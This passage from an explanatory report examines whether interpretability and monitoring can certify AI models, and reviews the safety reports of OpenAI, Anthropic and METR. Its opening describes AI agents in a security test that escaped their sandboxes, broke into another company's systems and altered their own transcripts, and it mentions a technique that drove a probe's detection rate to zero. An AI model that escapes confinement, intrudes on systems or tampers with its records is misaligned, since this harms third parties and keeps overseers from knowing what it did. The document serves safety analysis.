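An incident in July 2026 shows why developers might want a monitor that doesn't rely on text. AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked into ways of altering their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small successful alterations. Activations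 would have been a separate source of evidence, but the investigators couldn't run the main model.

Activations aren't tamper-proof either. Henry, who builds probes, cites an experiment in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Nanda's own team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act over long periods in complex environments. OpenAI's agents fit that description.

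The November 2026 survey is closer to Nanda's view than to Amodei's. Barez and colleagues say that many researchers assume that understanding models makes them safer, but that this assumption is largely untested. They call interpretability one part of a defence in depth, not a guarantee on its own. They also report that current tools for reading activations gave no clear benefit to AI agents auditing other models.

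The same survey lists tasks that require studying a model's internals, including verifying that the model lacks a capability and giving guarantees that extend beyond tested inputs. Certification would require these tasks, but the survey warns that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do.

In a recent essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the interpretability company Goodfire makes the much bolder claim that people can now understand most of the neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. It acknowledges that its figures come from preliminary audits, that its example from the largest model is a hand-picked slice, and that it hasn't begun full audits at that scale. Even if the claim holds up, understanding most neurons one at a time would still leave open what the rest do and what they all do together.

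### What developers infer

None of these writers claims that anyone can certify a large model's mechanism today, and developers' own safety reports don't depend on such certification. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists three approaches: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. It doesn't list reading a model's internals as a separate approach, though auditors could use that method.

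Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a series of graded claims, one of which is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment. The overall claim is stronger than any single argument for it, since none of the four supports a rating stronger than "unlikely".

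That can be reasonable if the arguments fail for different reasons. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, and it presumably looked for it with similar methods. If those methods miss some kinds of misalignment, two of the arguments are weakened at once. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some forms of misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than it expects.

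METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Material that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

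METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. That argument doesn't require understanding a model's mechanism, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.
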